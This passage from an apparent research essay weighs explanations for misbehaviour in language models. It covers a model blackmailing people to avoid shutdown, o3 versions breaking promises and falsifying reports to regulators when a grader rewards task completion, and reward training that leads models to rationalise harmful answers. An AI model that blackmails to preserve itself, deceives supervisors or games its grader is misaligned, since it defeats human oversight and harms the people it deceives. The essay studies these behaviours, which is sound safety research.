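A simpler explanation is that the model was trying too hard to follow its instructions. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the model's stated goal is to serve American interests. Kutasov and colleagues quote reasoning in which the model calls this its "primary directive" and chooses blackmail because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing the goal. A model could reach this conclusion by reasoning from its goal, without having read any stories about AI systems that resist shutdown.

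However, the goal alone is not enough to produce blackmail. After training on advice, the model considered blackmail in the same scenario but decided that its goal did not justify every means, and it accepted the shutdown. The goal may have given the model a motive, while the gap in safety training left it without a clear limit on how to pursue that goal. Running the scenario with and without the goal at each stage of training would show how much the goal and the gap each contribute.

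The model might also be continuing the scenario as if it were fiction. Kutasov and colleagues treat this as part of the fallback hypothesis, but there are two possible explanations. The model may be predicting that AI systems behave badly, or that a story will use the details it has introduced. An email that reveals an affair shortly before a shutdown looks like a plot device, and a good predictor of fiction would predict that someone uses it, whether the character in danger was an AI or a human.

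These two ideas have different implications for a real workplace. If the model expects AI systems to act badly, it might act badly even during an ordinary shutdown with no scandal in the inbox. If the plot matters most, a more mundane scenario should reduce blackmail even when the threat to the model stays the same. The name test doesn't distinguish between the two ideas, because a new name could make the AI seem less like Claude and also make the scene seem more like fiction.

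### Habits learned from reward

Training on difficult tasks could have taught a model to complete them by any means the scoring allowed. In situations its safety training didn't cover, the model might then fall back on that habit rather than on anything it learned in pretraining.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is difficult to measure because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers, as long as both want the same thing. The researchers therefore taught models that the two disagreed:

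1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.
2. They trained one copy of each version on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task.

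The documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, never what a model did, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. If *R* is the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, its sensitivity to the grader is

*R*(grader rewards completion) − *R*(grader rewards honesty).

The difference was 16 points (40% − 24%) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. Before reading the documents, the late version had already broken its promise in nearly 87% of runs, so it was behaving much as if the grader rewarded completion. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

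A greater ability to learn from documents doesn't easily explain the change. In tests of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the later versions became more sensitive to the grader's preferences when these conflicted with someone else's. They changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders.

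All the versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain why the later ones followed the grader more. This is good evidence that reward can create a willingness to deceive that grows during training, but it doesn't show that reward caused Claude's blackmail. The experiment covers one training run of another company's model, and the honesty tasks did not involve blackmail. The rise was also smaller and less certain in some of the programming tests. Still, the result makes Anthropic's decision to test only harmlessness training a more serious limitation.

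Reward can also override guidance that a model has clearly received. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. Models that had learned a constitution did so for 60% of requests at that point, but by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's.

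Of the harmful answers from the models with a constitution, 92% first gave a reason why the rules did not apply, for example that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. A model that gives such reasons has not simply forgotten its rules and does not lack guidance, so the fallback hypothesis can't explain this kind of misbehaviour.

### Models that revert after further training

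Some research suggests that post-training is inherently less stable than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, and argue that when new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus.

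To test this, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of one model with more pretraining.

These experiments do not directly support the fallback hypothesis, because the models reverted after further training changed their weights, and a deadline or a threat in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The experiments also concern the total amount of pretraining, not how often the corpus contained a particular response.

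A second set of experiments suggests that reversion works in both directions. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models to misbehave and found that a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour. A pull towards pretraining could explain this, since the models had not misbehaved much to begin with. But it does not explain why, after models were brought back to their original scores, those with more of the initial training relearned the misbehaviour faster. Some trace of that training therefore remained even when the models' behaviour seemed normal again.

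Huang and colleagues also found that models lost their safety training faster when the examples had been very similar to each other. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull away from safe replies is

−*s* Σ *a_i*² + (1 − *s*) Σ *b_j*²,

where *s* is the chance of a safe reply, and *a_i* and *b_j* are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe and unsafe replies. Suppose *s* is 90% and unsafe replies are equally likely to begin with any of ten tokens. If every safe reply begins with the same token, the result is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, less than a tenth as strong. A clinic whose model had learned a single stock refusal might therefore lose that safeguard quickly if it later trained the model on its own records.

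*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that examples do the most damage when they differ most from what the safe model would have predicted.

Tice and colleagues found no such reversion when they gave their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of harmless training, on multiple-choice questions and programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels after post-training and did not return to those from the end of pretraining. This is evidence against elasticity as a general rule, at least for harmless training.

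The amount and variety of the earlier training may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' models had learned from more than two million varied conversations, while Ji and colleagues trained theirs on at most 10,000 examples and then on opposing ones. However, Huang and colleagues saw safety decline even when the later training used ordinary instructions, so opposing examples aren't always needed to cause a decline. The tests also differed. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written answers, while the other two groups judged the models' own replies.

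### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how often a response to pressure appears in pretraining and then measures what the finished model does with and without pressure. Tice and colleagues come closest, having varied the pretraining text about AI while keeping post-training the same. Even with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good AI behavior made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the test did not compare calm and pressured versions of the same situation.

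Baines and colleagues varied a mild form of pressure, the price of following the charter. When the later examples fitted both hiring rules, models that had read about the charter followed it about as often when it became more expensive. When 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew instead, the models followed the charter much less as the price rose. In that case, a higher price weakened the documents' influence, but according to the common claim about repetition, pressure should strengthen it. However, a price difference in an invented shipping business is very different from a threat of replacement.

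A fuller experiment would need several parts:

1. Three pretraining corpora of equal size, planned like the corpora of stories about desperate characters. An AI assistant under a deadline skips a safety check in 10% of 1,000 documents in the first, 60% of 1,000 in the second and 60% of 10,000 in the third.
2. Two kinds of post-training, each given to a copy of every model. One includes tasks with deadlines and tools, and the other leaves them out.
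3. Matched tasks with and without a deadline. Some should resemble the documents and others should be unfamiliar, and none should give the model a goal that conflicts with the safety check.

The relevant measure is a difference between differences, as with the clinic's juice recommendations. Let *D* be how much more often the model skips the check under a deadline when trained on the second corpus instead of the first, minus the same difference without a deadline. If the fallback hypothesis is right, *D* should be clearly above zero when post-training leaves out deadlines and close to zero when it includes them. Comparing the third corpus with the second in the same way would show whether repetition matters apart from the proportion of bad examples. If the models skip the check equally often whichever corpus they were trained on, the goal in the prompt or the training on rewarded tasks would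 be a better explanation.

Such an experiment needs many runs, because *D* combines four uncertain rates. If each rate is around 20%, 400 runs per rate give *D* a margin of error of about 8 points, and 2,500 runs reduce it to about 3. The researchers would also have to pretrain more than one model on each corpus, since two models can differ by chance. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so three models for each of the three corpora would take about 180,000 hours before any post-training. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining would take much less computing, but it wouldn't show whether the same text has the same effect when it appears earlier in pretraining.
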